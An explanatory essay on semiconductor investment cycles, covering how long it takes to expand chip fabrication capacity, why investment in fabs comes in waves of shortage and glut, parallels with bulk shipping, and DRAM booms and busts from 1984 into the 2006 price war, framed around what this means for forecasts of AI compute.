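# Semiconductor investment cycles, shortages and overbuilds: what they show about how chip supply responds to demand

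## What has to happen before more chips can be made?

Semiconductor chips are small pieces of patterned silicon that compute and store data in electronic devices. Companies make them in factories called fabs, which cost billions of dollars and take years to build. The industry has a long history of shortages followed by gluts. How soon capacity follows a jump in demand matters to anyone who forecasts AI through computing power, or "compute". In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, Epoch AI argues that few factors predict AI progress as well as compute adjusted for better software. If that is right, how fast fabs can expand is one of the limits on AI.

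### How a chip is made

A fab starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and builds many copies of a chip on it at once by adding, patterning and etching one layer after another. Kleinhans and Hess (2021), in *Understanding the global chip shortages*, report that this can take up to 1,500 steps, some repeated hundreds of times. A wafer spends 12 weeks in the fab on average and sometimes 20. It then goes to another plant for testing, cutting and packaging, which means putting each bare chip in a housing with electrical connections. The whole process can take more than six months. The usual measure of a fab's capacity is wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it can begin processing each month.

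Production lines built for one kind of chip are poorly suited to making another. Logic chips, which compute, and memory chips, which store data, come from different lines. Manufacturing processes also come in generations, called nodes. The newest ("leading-edge") nodes make processors for phones and data centers, while older ("mature") nodes still supply cars and appliances. Even within a generation, a customer cannot easily switch manufacturers. Kleinhans and Hess point out that engineers design a chip for one manufacturer's process, so a design for Samsung's 5-nanometer line cannot be made on the 5-nanometer line of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs.

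An AI accelerator, which trains and runs AI models, needs capacity at several stages of production. A leading-edge logic fab makes its processor, and a memory fab makes its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked DRAM, the fast working memory of computers. A packaging line then joins the two. TSMC had to expand capacity for CoWoS, its packaging process, before it could ship more accelerators. If one of these stages is already full, adding capacity at another yields no extra accelerators.

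### Ways to raise output, from fastest to slowest

The quickest way to make more chips is to raise utilisation, the share of existing fabs' capacity in use. The extra wafers take about three months to process, and turning them into finished chips takes up to three months more. But fabs seldom have much spare capacity, because their equipment costs so much that, according to Kleinhans and Hess, a fab is profitable only if it runs around the clock at 80% utilisation or more. *Increasing Chip Production*, a fact sheet from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, treats anything above 80% as full utilisation and shows the industry running above 95% from December 2020. Going from 80% to 95% gives a company a one-time increase of about 19% in wafer output.

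A fab can also raise its output by adding a few tools at its bottleneck, the slowest group of machines, which limits the whole line. How long this takes depends on the machine and its supplier, and many kinds of equipment have only one supplier. Regulatory approval can add to the wait. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes an Intel fab in Oregon whose flexible air-pollution permit let the company make 150 to 200 changes to equipment and processes without seeking approval for each, saving hundreds of business days in total. That total doesn't show how long any one change would have been delayed, but it suggests that small improvements are not always quick.

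The next option is to convert a line to another product or a newer node. The Korea Herald reported in early 2026 that converting a memory line takes months, because engineers have to reconfigure the equipment and then wait for the yield, the share of chips that work, to settle. Output can fall before it rises. Conversion also takes capacity away from whatever the line made before. TSMC said in its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it was converting 5-nanometer tools to 3-nanometer work. This helps with AI chips only to the extent that TSMC can spare the 5-nanometer output.

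A company with an empty cleanroom, the dust-controlled floor where the tools stand, can equip it in one to two years. In early 2026, Samsung was reportedly adding DRAM lines at an existing plant in Pyeongtaek. This would take about a year and raise output by up to 120,000 wafers a month by early 2027, or 18% of the company's estimated monthly total. TSMC's second fab in Arizona will take longer. Construction was complete by April 2026, but TSMC scheduled volume production for the second half of 2027, at least 15 months later.

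Buying an existing fab, as the American memory maker Micron did at Tongluo in Taiwan, saves the time needed to build one. The buyer usually still has to bring in its own tools and process, so the wait is probably closer to that for an empty cleanroom than for a line already running. Firms also reuse their own old plants. TSMC plans to wind down two fabs that process small, older wafer sizes and use the space to support leading-edge production.

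Building a new fab is the slowest of these. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts in April 2026 that construction takes two to three years and the ramp to full output takes another one to two. He was partly answering a question about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to make his own chips, so he had some reason to stress how hard chipmaking is. But his estimate for construction agrees with the independent data discussed below. The wait is even longer if the process node does not yet exist. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that developing a new technology, building capacity for it and ramping it up takes five to seven years.

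### The stages of a new fab

The first stage is permits and design, which takes much longer in some countries than in others. Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on close to 300 fabs, estimates that it takes 14 to 20 months in the United States and 6 to 13 in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. VerWey warned that if federal subsidies brought an American fab under the National Environmental Policy Act, it might need a type of review that had averaged 4.5 years across 1,276 projects of all kinds. The United States has since exempted certain fabs from that review.

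Then the builders put up the shell and fit out the cleanroom. A large modern fab, with a cleanroom of about 40,000 square metres, takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, according to a Semiconductor Digest report of a talk by Exyte's Herbert Blaschitz. Equipment can go in once part of the fab is ready. At a GlobalFoundries plant in Singapore, Exyte moved in the first tool 12 months after driving the first foundation pile, on what it calls a fast-track schedule.

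Tools account for most of the cost of a fab. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* puts equipment at over 80% of capital expenditure, or capex. VerWey estimates that the shell takes 20 to 40%, which leaves 60 to 80% for everything else. A large fab holds about 2,000 tools, each with about 50 connections for supplies such as power, gases and chemicals. Lithography machines print the circuit patterns, and each of the most advanced ones ships in 40 freight containers. A chipmaker can therefore build a shell early for a fraction of the full cost and decide later whether to equip it, which shortens the wait by a year or more if demand comes.

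After the tools are installed, the fab has to qualify them. Engineers run test wafers until the process gives consistent results, and customers check that the chips meet their specifications. The fab can sell chips only after these checks, and it sells few at first because it starts few wafers and a larger share of the chips on them fail. The yield ramp, during which that share falls, accounts for most of Wei's "one to two years".

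### How long new fabs have taken

VerWey compiled the best long record of fab construction times. He used the World Fab Forecast, an industry database, to measure the time from the start of construction to the start of production for 635 greenfield fabs (new plants rather than extensions of old ones). The projects ran from 1990 to 2020 and took an average of 682 days, or about 1.9 years. The table compares his regional averages with Exyte's recent estimates, which cover fewer places.

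| Region | Construction start to production, 1990–2020 average (VerWey) | Permits and design before construction starts (Exyte, in Tom's Hardware) | Construction (Exyte, same source) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days (1.6 years) | – | – |
| South Korea | 620 days (1.7 years) | – | – |
| Taiwan | 654 days (1.8 years) | 6 months | 13 months |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 days (1.9 years) | 10 months (Europe) | 24 months (Europe) |
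| China | 701 days (1.9 years) | – | – |
| Americas | 736 days (2.0 years) | 14 months (US) | 24 months (US) |
| Southeast Asia | 781 days (2.1 years) | 7 months (Singapore, Malaysia) | 16 months (Singapore, Malaysia) |

Build times in the fastest and slowest regions differ by only about six and a half months. Size also seems to matter little. For the largest fabs, those with 100,000 or more wafer starts per month, regional averages ranged from 655 to 731 days. Build times changed most in the United States, where the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22. Taiwan took 610 days in the 1990s and 642 in the 2010s, and China had fallen to 675 by then. Thirty years of data therefore show little sign that the industry was learning to build faster.

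These averages understate the wait that matters for forecasting. VerWey measures from the start of construction, after the company has decided to build and obtained its first permits, to the start of production, before output ramps up. His sample includes only fabs that reached production by December 2020, so it omits projects that were started but then abandoned or still unfinished. He also excludes expansions of existing fabs, which leading firms such as Samsung and TSMC often undertake and which may well be faster.

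Exyte's figures cover the start of the process, but their endpoint is less clear. They total 38 months in the United States and 19 in Taiwan. Semiconductor Digest says the American total runs until wafer production can start, while Exyte ends the Taiwanese total at "handover", which seems to mean the point where the builders leave. Handover fits the older data better. VerWey's averages for the 2010s, from construction to production, were about 21 months in Taiwan and 30 in the United States, while Exyte gives 13 and 24 months for construction. The difference of six to eight months would be roughly the time needed to finish installing and qualifying tools, though the two samples differ and this is only an inference.

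The time to build is the interval from the decision to add capacity to the first saleable output. Exyte's shortest permit times and VerWey's figures for the 2010s put it at roughly 27 months in Taiwan and 44 in the United States. Adding TSMC's one to two years of ramp puts full output three to four years after the decision in Taiwan and closer to five in the United States.

SEMI (2025), the industry association behind the World Fab Forecast, expected 18 fabs to start construction in 2025 and most of them to begin operating in 2026 or 2027, which is in line with VerWey. But some recent announcements suggest much shorter waits. In April 2026, TSMC listed a new 3-nanometer fab in Tainan for volume production in the first half of 2027. In October 2026, Liu reported in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that the company would add another in the same city, with production in the first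 half of 2028. The waits are roughly 9 to 14 months from the April announcement and 15 to 20 months from the October report. Wei had said in the April call that there were no shortcuts, so TSMC had most likely chosen the sites and begun some of the work before it announced the fabs. Because an announcement can come after the decision to build, timing fabs from press releases makes supply look more responsive than it is.

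### Time to build and delivery lead time

News reports during a shortage often quote the delivery lead time, which is how long a customer waits between ordering a chip and receiving it. This is different from time to build, though the two are easy to confuse. The wait may be days if the chip is in stock, but if the supplier has to make it, the wait is the months of production plus the time the order spends in the queue.

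Suppose a fab can ship 100,000 chips a month and orders rise to 120,000. The backlog grows by 20,000 a month, and after ten months it equals two months of output, so a new customer waits two months longer than before. If orders then fall to 80,000, the backlog is gone in another ten months. Lead times have risen and fallen while the fab's capacity stayed the same. A company that started building a new fab when the first orders ran late would still be building it.

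### Capacity and the compute stock

Capacity is a flow, measured in wafers or chips per month. AI developers train and run their models on a stock, the total computing power of all the chips in use at a given time. *GATE* makes the same distinction when it tracks how investment builds up a stock of compute. The stock grows whenever new chips add more computing power than retired chips remove, so it can grow for years while capacity stays the same. Better designs contribute to this growth because a newer chip can do more computing with the same area of silicon, but they improve only the chips that a fab has yet to make.

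In an invented case, the world has 10 million equally powerful accelerators, and fabs make 6 million more each year. Capacity does not grow and nobody retires a chip. After one year the stock is 16 million, a rise of 60%. After two years it is 22 million, up 38% on the year before, and after four it is 34 million, with growth down to 21% a year. If owners instead retire a fifth of the stock each year, growth slows faster and stops at 30 million, where the 6 million new chips only replace the 6 million scrapped.

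If no chips are retired and new fabs double capacity at the start of the third year, the stock at the end of the fourth year is 46 million chips. If those fabs come two years late, it is 34 million. The delay halves chip production for two years and leaves the world with about a quarter less compute at the end of them.

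## Why does investment in chip factories come in waves?

A company that decides to build a fab today will sell its first chips from it in roughly two to four years, so it has to guess what demand will be by then. Its rivals are guessing from much the same news. If they all guess too high, the result is an overbuild, which means that when the new fabs open, the industry can make more chips than customers will buy at prices that cover the full cost of that capacity.

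Five mechanisms could make investment bunch. Chip factories take a long time to build. Firms may ignore capacity that their rivals have already ordered, and customers may order more chips than they need. Some firms build to drive rivals out. Firms may also delay as long as they can, because they can't undo the investment, and then all order at once. Several of these mechanisms can operate in the same boom, but each leaves somewhat different evidence in orders, prices and building plans.

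### Delay, and the orders already placed

The oldest explanation comes from farming. When pork is expensive, farmers breed more pigs. Those pigs later reach the market together and the price falls, so farmers cut their herds and pork eventually becomes expensive again. Economists call this the hog cycle, or the cobweb, after the shape it traces on a supply-and-demand graph. Kerekes (2016), in *a simple guide to semiconductor memory boom-bust cycles*, calls it the best analogy for the memory business in the 1980s, though he thinks competition between suppliers has also played a part.

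The swings fade or grow depending on how strongly farmers and buyers respond to price. Suppose farmers raise output by 5% when the price is 10% above normal, and each extra 1% of output lowers the price by 3%. The next price is 15% below normal. Farmers then cut output to 7.5% below normal, which raises the next price to 22.5% above normal. If each 1% of output moved the price by only 1%, the swings would halve each time.

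These farmers face a delay, and they also mistakenly assume that today's price will last. A hypothetical chip industry shows how much the delay and the mistake each contribute to the waves. Its capacity is 100, and in year 0 demand jumps from 100 to 130 and stays there. Each year the firms order enough capacity to close half the gap they see, and each order arrives two years later. In the first case, they calculate the gap as demand minus current capacity. In the second, they also subtract the capacity already on order.

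| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity if firms ignore what is on order | 100 | 100 | 115 | 130 | 137.5 |
| New orders they place | 15 | 15 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Capacity if firms subtract what is on order | 100 | 100 | 115 | 122.5 | 126.25 |
| New orders they place | 15 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The firms in the first case order another 15 in year 1, because nothing has arrived yet and the gap still looks like 30. By year 3 capacity matches demand and they stop ordering, but another 7.5 is still on its way, so they end up with almost 6% too much. In the second case capacity rises gradually towards 130 and never passes it. The delay is the same in both cases, so delay alone does not cause a glut, though it does cause a shortage that lasts at least as long as the time to build.

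Ignoring outstanding orders causes a larger overshoot when orders take longer to arrive. If they take three years instead of two, the firms that ignore them place three orders of 15 before anything arrives, and capacity peaks at 152.5, or 17% above demand. If orders take only one year, each arrives before the firms place the next, so capacity doesn't overshoot.

A real firm knows its own orders, so any orders it overlooks would have to be its rivals'. If four firms each plan to fill 40% of a supply gap, their plans add up to 160% of it. Secrecy can't fully explain this mistake, since firms can look up each other's projects in SEMI's World Fab Forecast. But announced plans can slip or change, and a firm may believe that its rivals' fabs will open late while its own opens on time.

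Excess chip capacity also lasts longer than a surplus of pork, because a fab can produce for many years. It lasts until demand grows enough to use it or companies close plants.

### Orders that overstate demand

The explanation so far has assumed that firms know what demand is. But a chipmaker mostly sees orders from companies that put chips into other products, and those orders can swing much more than sales to the final buyers, a pattern called the bullwhip effect.

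One cause is the way companies manage their stock. Suppose a shop sells 100 devices a month and keeps two months' sales in stock. Sales then rise to 110 a month and stay there. The shop now wants a stock of 220, so it orders 130 devices, 110 to replace what it sold and 20 to build up its stock. The device maker also keeps two months' worth of chips, and it assumes the shop will keep ordering 130 devices a month. It therefore orders 190 chips, 130 for the devices and 60 for its stock. The next month the shop orders only 110 devices, which leaves the device maker with 40 more chips in stock than it needs, so it orders 70. A lasting 10% rise in sales has caused monthly chip orders to go from 100 to 190 and then down to 70.

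Rationing makes this worse. A customer that expects a supplier to fill only half of each order has reason to order twice what it needs, or to place the same order with two suppliers and cancel one later, as some chip buyers did in 2021. If the chipmaker sizes a new fab to meet those orders, the extra orders will be gone long before the fab opens.

Kerekes thinks memory makers are especially exposed to such errors because, however much data they collect, they are cut off from the end markets. Customers' figures can also understate demand. Lee's (2015) case study of the DRAM industry, *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle*, reports that PC makers underestimated their own sales in 2006, which misled DRAM makers and contributed to a shortage. The PC makers had forecast badly rather than double ordered, but in both cases chipmakers planned from their customers' figures and could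 not see final demand.

### Building to drive rivals out

Lee and others compare capacity races in DRAM to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves they crash. In a simple example, two firms must each decide whether to build. If both hold back, each earns 3. If only one builds, it earns 5 and the other earns 1. If both build, the glut makes each lose 2.

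A firm should build if it expects its rival to hold back, but it should hold back if it expects its rival to build, because gaining 1 is better than losing 2. Each firm therefore gains by convincing the other that it will build no matter what. It may be able to do this by announcing expansion plans or starting construction early. If neither can convince the other, the game has an equilibrium in which each builds with a probability of 40%. Both then build 16% of the time, even though each understands the game perfectly. Building is more profitable if a glut would bankrupt the rival, because the survivor can charge more afterwards. A firm with a lot of cash can reasonably hope to be the survivor.

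But firms can have other reasons to build during a slump. Lee describes DRAM as a race to cut the cost of each bit of memory. The price of a 4-megabit chip fell from about $40 to about $2 within four years of large-scale production, and firms that could not cut their costs as fast did not survive. Larger plants and newer processes lower costs, as does experience, because yields improve as a plant produces more. A firm can therefore benefit from producing more now than would maximise its current profit. But upgrades also add to supply, so if every firm upgrades to survive low prices, prices fall further. Moving from a 70-nanometer to a 60-nanometer process raised DRAM output by about 30% on average, according to figures Lee cites from the research firm DRAMeXchange.

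Running existing fabs through a glut is even weaker evidence that a chipmaker wants to ruin anyone. Kerekes's page quotes Ernie Maddock, then Micron's chief financial officer, as saying in January 2017 that there are "almost no circumstances" in which a memory maker would choose to leave capacity idle. Most of a fab's costs are fixed, so selling chips at any price above the cost of materials, power and other running expenses is better than leaving the fab idle.

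Better evidence would be a firm that responds to a rival's expansion by adding capacity after prices have fallen, even though it has a more profitable option. Samsung's conduct in the DRAM price war of 2007–2009 comes close. When DRAM prices plunged in 2005, Samsung had switched DRAM lines to NAND flash (memory that keeps data without power), but this time it chose not to. Lee interprets this as Samsung defending its lead, but he offers a narrative without a formal model, so he cannot separate that motive from the race to cut costs.

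### Waiting because a fab cannot be unbuilt

The last mechanism makes firms build too late. Suppose a fab costs $10 billion, and in a year the firm will learn whether a jump in demand is going to last. The fab will be worth $18 billion if the demand lasts and $6 billion if it doesn't. With equal odds, the fab is worth $12 billion on average, so building now brings an expected gain of $2 billion. If the firm waits, it builds only if the demand is going to last, so it gains $8 billion half the time, or $4 billion on average. Waiting is better unless a year's delay costs more than $2 billion in lost sales and market share.

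Economists call the ability to delay an investment a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy something later. According to *Specification and Estimation of the Real Options Markup*, when an investment is uncertain and irreversible, a project's value must exceed its cost by some margin before a firm should go ahead. Investment can then come in a wave because projects in the same market reach that margin at about the same time. No firm orders a new plant for months, even though prices would cover its cost, and then many do.

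A chipmaker that builds a factory shell early and buys the tools later can still delay or cancel the tool purchases if demand weakens. Empty cleanrooms are therefore a natural response to uncertain demand, and counting them as capacity would overstate what firms have committed to.

The chicken game gives firms a reason to build early. Waiting has little value if a rival will take the customers in the meantime, or if chip prices are falling so fast that a late fab misses the profitable years. Kerekes argues that memory makers fear being shut out of a market more than a temporary surplus, because a firm that stays in gets another chance in the next boom. On that view, building also preserves the option to remain a supplier.

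### Waves without mistakes

Firms can follow a sensible rule and still end up with a glut. Suppose that in the earlier example, demand falls back to 100 in year 2. The careful firms, which subtract what is on order, stop ordering at once, but their earlier orders still arrive and bring their capacity to 122.5 by year 3. The careless firms would have 130. Both groups have overbuilt, and an observer who saw only the empty fabs and low prices could not tell which firms had been careful.

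The firms' forecasts are therefore more informative than the glut. If demand shocks are unforeseeable, firms will sometimes build too much and sometimes too little, and nothing they knew when they ordered would have predicted which. If firms habitually ignore their rivals, heavy ordering should predict poor returns. Detecting that pattern takes many cycles, and the chip industry has had only a modest number.

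Even in a single case, it can be hard to say what was foreseeable. Lee reports that DRAM makers expanded before the launch of Microsoft's Windows Vista in 2007 because Windows 95 had greatly increased demand for memory. Experts expected the average PC to need at least twice as much DRAM, but Vista did not raise demand enough to absorb the new supply. The firms may have been unlucky, or they may have put too much weight on a single precedent from 12 years earlier.

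Finance can also produce waves, because a firm that can pay for a fab only during a boom will build then, whatever it expects prices to be later. Lee says most DRAM makers with older plants could not afford the more efficient 12-inch wafer plants until the unusual profits of 2006, and then rushed to invest. Credit was also easy, and he cites a report that Taiwan's financial sector lent or otherwise supplied $25.14 billion to the island's DRAM makers.

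The table sets out what to look for in an actual episode. No single sign is conclusive.

| Explanation | While prices are high | When the new capacity arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Delay alone | Supply stays short for at least the time to build | Prices settle at a level that covers full cost |
| Ignoring rivals' orders | Firms' plans add up to more than the demand they forecast | Overbuild even if demand holds up |
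| Inflated orders | Chip orders grow much faster than sales of finished products | Customers have cancelled and are using up stocks, while final sales hold steady |
| Driving rivals out | Firms answer each other's expansion plans | Firms keep adding capacity after prices fall, and weaker ones leave |
| Waiting | Firms hold back although prices would cover a new fab, or build shells without tools | The shortage has lasted longer than the time to build |
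| Unforeseeable demand | Plans match reasonable forecasts made at the time | Overbuild only if demand falls short of those forecasts |

### The evidence from shipping

Some of the most careful tests of these ideas concern ships. Like fabs, ships are expensive, take years to build and last for decades. Owners often sell them second-hand, and the prices show what buyers thought a ship's future earnings were worth at the time. This information is rarely available for fabs.

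*Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2015) studied dry bulk carriers, which haul cargoes such as ore and grain. It found that when earnings were high, used ships sold at high prices and owners ordered many new ones, but low returns followed. Buyers who understood the cycle would have known that high earnings would soon attract new ships, and they would have paid no more for a ship than its likely future earnings justified. The paper then estimated a model in which owners expect a change in demand to last longer than it does and only partly allow for the ships that competitors will order in response.

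That is good evidence that bad luck doesn't explain everything, because the poor returns were predictable from earnings that every owner could see. It is weaker evidence for the two errors. Investors who accept lower returns in good times, perhaps because they worry less about risk then, would produce the same pattern without misjudging anything.

Kalouptsidi (2014), in *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping*, studied the effect of the delay itself. She modelled how ships enter and leave the fleet, using resale prices to measure directly what a ship was worth to its owner. Build times in shipping get longer when many owners order at once. In her model, prices were highest when build times lengthened in this way, lower when they were constant, and lowest when there was no build time at all. This fits with Greenwood and Hanson's results, since owners can face a real delay and also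 misjudge what will happen at the end of it.

Economists have also often used shipping to study when investors should wait. *Real options econometrics for aggregate tanker investment decisions* notes that Dixit and Pindyck's influential 1994 book spent more than 30 pages on when tanker owners should enter and leave the market. *Optimal investment timing in the dry bulk shipping sector* (2015) applied a model of competing investors to Capesize ships, the largest class of dry bulk carrier, from January 2000 to May 2013. Removing construction delays from the model lowered the value at which ordering made sense, so long build times give owners a reason to wait for better conditions. *Investment triggering analysis in dry bulk shipping sector* reports that uncertainty made investment less likely, and that the effect was stronger where investment was harder to reverse. It measured reversibility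 by how easily owners could resell a five-year-old ship and at what discount to a new one.

### How far ships resemble fabs

The wait for a new ship is similar to the wait for a new fab. The shipbroker IFCHOR GALBRAITHS, in *Average lead time for new bulk carrier orders have risen* (2025), put the average wait for a new bulk carrier at more than two and a half years in April 2025. This was the longest in seven years, and falls between the times to build a new fab in Taiwan and in the United States. Shipyards were full and gave priority to container ships, which earned them higher margins. Similarly, a few equipment suppliers with full order books can delay many fabs.

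The two industries differ most in ownership. Lee argues that low barriers to entry keep shipping cyclical, because every boom attracts newcomers. The smallest efficient chip plant cost $4 million in 1971 and $3 billion in 2004, and by 2014 three companies dominated DRAM. A firm with two large rivals can hardly overlook what they are building, so the neglect that Greenwood and Hanson describe should be weaker in DRAM than in shipping. But a firm has more reason to outbuild its rivals when it has only two, so the chicken game should matter more in DRAM.

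Lee expected the concentration to stabilize the market. His hypothesis is that violent cycles bankrupt weaker firms until the survivors are few enough to restrain capacity, provided no newcomers enter and no outside technology replaces the product. When he wrote, DRAM prices had been stable since 2013. But according to Kerekes's page, DRAMeXchange announced in 2018 that nine consecutive quarters of rising DRAM prices had ended. Having three large producers had evidently not been enough to keep prices steady.

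Technology also changes faster in chipmaking than in shipping. A ten-year-old ship can still carry ore at a competitive cost, while an old memory process soon becomes too expensive to run, so chipmakers lose more than shipowners do by postponing investment. Chipmakers can also add a good deal of memory output by upgrading, without new buildings, and shipping has no real equivalent.

The shipping results therefore apply best to standard memory chips, which many buyers can use and which sell at a market price. They apply less well to TSMC, which can ask its customers about their plans before it builds. TSMC still has to judge whether those plans are realistic, and inflated orders are probably a greater danger to it than overlooking a rival.

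## What did the memory booms and busts from 1984 to 2023 look like?

DRAM makers went through about eight booms between 1984 and 2021, and in several of the busts that followed they sold chips below cost. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) counts about 20 significant DRAM makers in the mid-1990s and three or four today.

### Why memory prices swing so far

One maker's DRAM chip does much the same job as another's. According to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *64K Dynamic Random Access Memory Components from Japan* (1986), a report on alleged dumping, Japanese and American chips had the same pin layout and were essentially interchangeable. A computer maker had to test a new supplier's chips before using them, which took a few weeks to six months. But it might already have approved three or four suppliers, and it could move its orders to whichever was cheapest.

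The cost of a fab keeps supply high even after prices fall. Suppose a chip costs $3 to make, of which $2 pays for the plant and $1 for materials, power and other running costs. If the price drops to $1.50, the maker loses $1.50 on every chip, but it keeps going because it would lose $2 by stopping. The price has to fall to $1, two-thirds below the full cost, before stopping makes sense. Makers do cut back eventually. Patel and colleagues put utilisation at about 95% in the strongest booms and as low as 50% in the worst slumps.

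The small number of makers also affects the size of the swings. A firm with a quarter of the market that expands its output by 40% adds 10% to world supply on its own. But three firms can limit their expansion more easily than twenty, so it isn't obvious in advance whether consolidation makes the swings larger or smaller.

Published price falls are hard to compare because contract and spot prices move differently and because memory gets cheaper even in good times. Flamm (1993), in *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy*, estimates that chipmakers sold 70 to 80% of their chips in the United States under contracts agreed months ahead. They sold the rest through distributors and the spot market, where prices rise above contract prices in a shortage and fall below them in a glut. The price of the 4-megabit chip fell by an average of 53% a year over its first four years of large-scale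 production. A price fall indicates a bust only if it is faster than that or takes the price below cost.

### More bits from the same wafers

Customers buy bits, while a fab's capacity is measured in wafers, and the two can grow at very different rates. A maker gets more bits from each wafer when it moves to a finer process, improves its yield or switches to larger wafers. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one.

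Moving from 70 to 60 nanometers had raised DRAM output by about 30%, and Lee cites an estimate that moving to 50 nanometers would add another 40 to 50%. A fab that made both moves would produce 82 to 95% more bits from the same number of wafers. It would need new tools but little or no new floor space.

Makers continue these upgrades when demand weakens, partly because they may have ordered the tools a year earlier. The supply of bits can therefore keep growing for some time after everyone has stopped building fabs.

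This source of growth has shrunk a great deal. Patel and colleagues estimate that DRAM density rose about 100-fold per decade at its fastest (58% a year) but only about twofold over the past decade (7% a year). The twofold figure is probably rough, because they also report that Samsung's 1c process gives about 70% more bits per wafer than its 1a process, two generations older, which is most of a doubling by itself.

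Even so, slower density growth makes new fabs much more important. Suppose demand for bits grows by 20% a year. When density was growing by 58% a year, makers could meet that demand while processing fewer wafers each year. With density growing by 7%, they need about 12% more wafers every year. Slower growth should also make gluts less severe, since upgrades add less unwanted supply, but it makes shortages harder to end without new fabs.

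### 1984–1988: a glut, then a shortage

Demand for memory was strong in 1983 and 1984, and firms in the United States and Japan invested heavily. The U.S. International Trade Commission reports that capital spending on DRAM at nine firms with American operations rose by 160% in 1984, to $564 million. Japanese companies doubled their capital spending for chips of all kinds, from $1.6 billion to $3.2 billion. Demand weakened that autumn. In October, Micron, then a small company, sharply cut the price of its 64-kilobit chip, and its competitors quickly followed.

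Prices then fell much faster than usual. A 256-kilobit chip cost $8.95 in January 1985 and $2.95 in September, according to Tedium (2016), which draws on the computer scientist John McCallum's analysis of prices in *BYTE* magazine. The price fell 67% in those eight months, whereas it would have fallen about 39% at the average pace of the later 4-megabit chip. American producers of 64-kilobit chips went from a gross profit of 33% of sales in 1984 to a gross loss of 23% in 1985.

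The number of bits sold kept growing through the slump. American customers bought 14% fewer DRAM chips in 1985 than in 1984, but many more of them were 256-kilobit chips, so by the Commission's counts the number of bits rose by roughly a third. Lower prices must account for some of that increase. Still, the glut came from supply growing faster than a market that was itself growing when measured in bits.

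In January 1985 John Laszlo, an analyst at the investment firm Hambrecht & Quist, warned that Japan already had excess capacity and that its chipmakers would raise capital spending by at least 25% that year. They instead cut it by about 19%, and capital spending on DRAM at the American plants fell by 26%, so firms had begun to react within about a year after prices fell sharply. But Japanese companies had scheduled 18 lines for 6-inch wafers to open between the middle of 1984 and the end of 1986, and American and European companies had scheduled another 16. Some of this capacity was due as much as two years after the fall in prices.

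National Semiconductor and AMD stopped making DRAM in the spring of 1985. In October, Mostek's parent company shut it down and Intel announced that it was leaving the DRAM business. Motorola also withdrew. The slump wasn't the only reason for these exits. According to a blog hosted by Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, Intel had held only 4 to 5% of the DRAM market during the preceding boom and was already pulling back.

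American producers accused their Japanese rivals of selling below cost to drive them out. Flamm tested whether such prices were good evidence of that intent by simulating the life cycle of a 1-megabit DRAM, with limited capacity and costs that fell as firms gained experience. He found that prices would drop below average cost for a time even if no firm was trying to drive out another. Low prices alone therefore don't prove the accusation, though his result doesn't rule it out.

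The dispute ended in 1986 with a trade agreement that set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips. The Japanese government pressed firms to cut DRAM output in the first half of 1987 to raise prices abroad, and it also guided their investment in new capacity. The computer industry then recovered, and by early 1988 American and European buyers faced a severe shortage. American spot prices roughly quadrupled within months.

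The industry went from too much memory to too little in about three years. Flamm gives three possible causes of the shortage, which may have worked together. Firms may have misjudged demand or how fast their yields would improve. The government may have held back too much output and investment. Or the Japanese makers, who by then dominated the market, may have colluded. The minimum prices probably weren't keeping prices up, since American contract prices for 256-kilobit chips stayed well above them from late 1987 to late 1989. Collusion is hard to establish for 1988, when fabs were running close to full capacity, but easier to suspect in 1989, when demand weakened and Japanese firms cut output to keep prices high.

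### 1993–2002: the PC boom and the dot-com crash

Memory makers were still cautious when Microsoft Windows raised the memory in a typical PC from 1 or 2 megabytes to between 4 and 8. Patel and colleagues report that most fabs ran at full capacity in 1993 and 1994 but still could not meet demand. Leading suppliers earned gross margins well above 50%. Japanese firms and newer Korean ones expanded aggressively. The chip industry's capital spending at one point exceeded 30% of the value of its production. Companies announced plans for about 50 fabs in 1995 and 1996.

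The shortage turned into a glut in those same two years, and DRAM prices fell by more than 60%. Any fab announced in 1996 would have opened in about 1998, well after the shortage ended. An anonymous wiki, *Prior DRAM cycles*, gives a steeper fall of about 80% for the 16-megabit chip between early 1995 and the end of 1996. But the 4-megabit chip lost a similar share of its price in an average two years, so makers leaving the business are better evidence of a bust than the fall in price. Texas Instruments, one of the few American makers to survive 1985, sold its DRAM business to Micron in 1998.

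It took part of the payment in Micron shares, which were cheap at the time. By June 2000 they had risen tenfold to a record $94.50, according to the Cadence blog. The dot-com crash then ended the boom, and Toshiba, which had led the market for 1-megabit chips, stopped making standard DRAM.

Lee dates the downfall of the leading Japanese makers to these years. Between 1993 and 2000, Samsung invested 4.7 times as much a year in DRAM as the average of the four largest Japanese makers, and it was the first to adopt 12-inch wafers. No new company entered the industry between 2000 and 2014.

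### 2006–2012: the price war

The next bust was the most destructive. Lee reconstructs it mainly from DRAMeXchange's weekly market notes, and partly from news reports. He argues that companies racing to grow and cut costs turned an ordinary boom into a disaster for most of the industry.

Every major DRAM maker was profitable in the last quarter of 2006, with operating margins from 12% at Micron to 43% at Powerchip of Taiwan. Samsung had 24% of the market. Three alliances between its larger rivals and Taiwanese or Chinese partners had 21 or 22% each, so all four groups could hope to lead the market. Elpida, Japan's last big DRAM maker, said it aimed to overtake Samsung after 2010 and planned four new 12-inch fabs with Powerchip.

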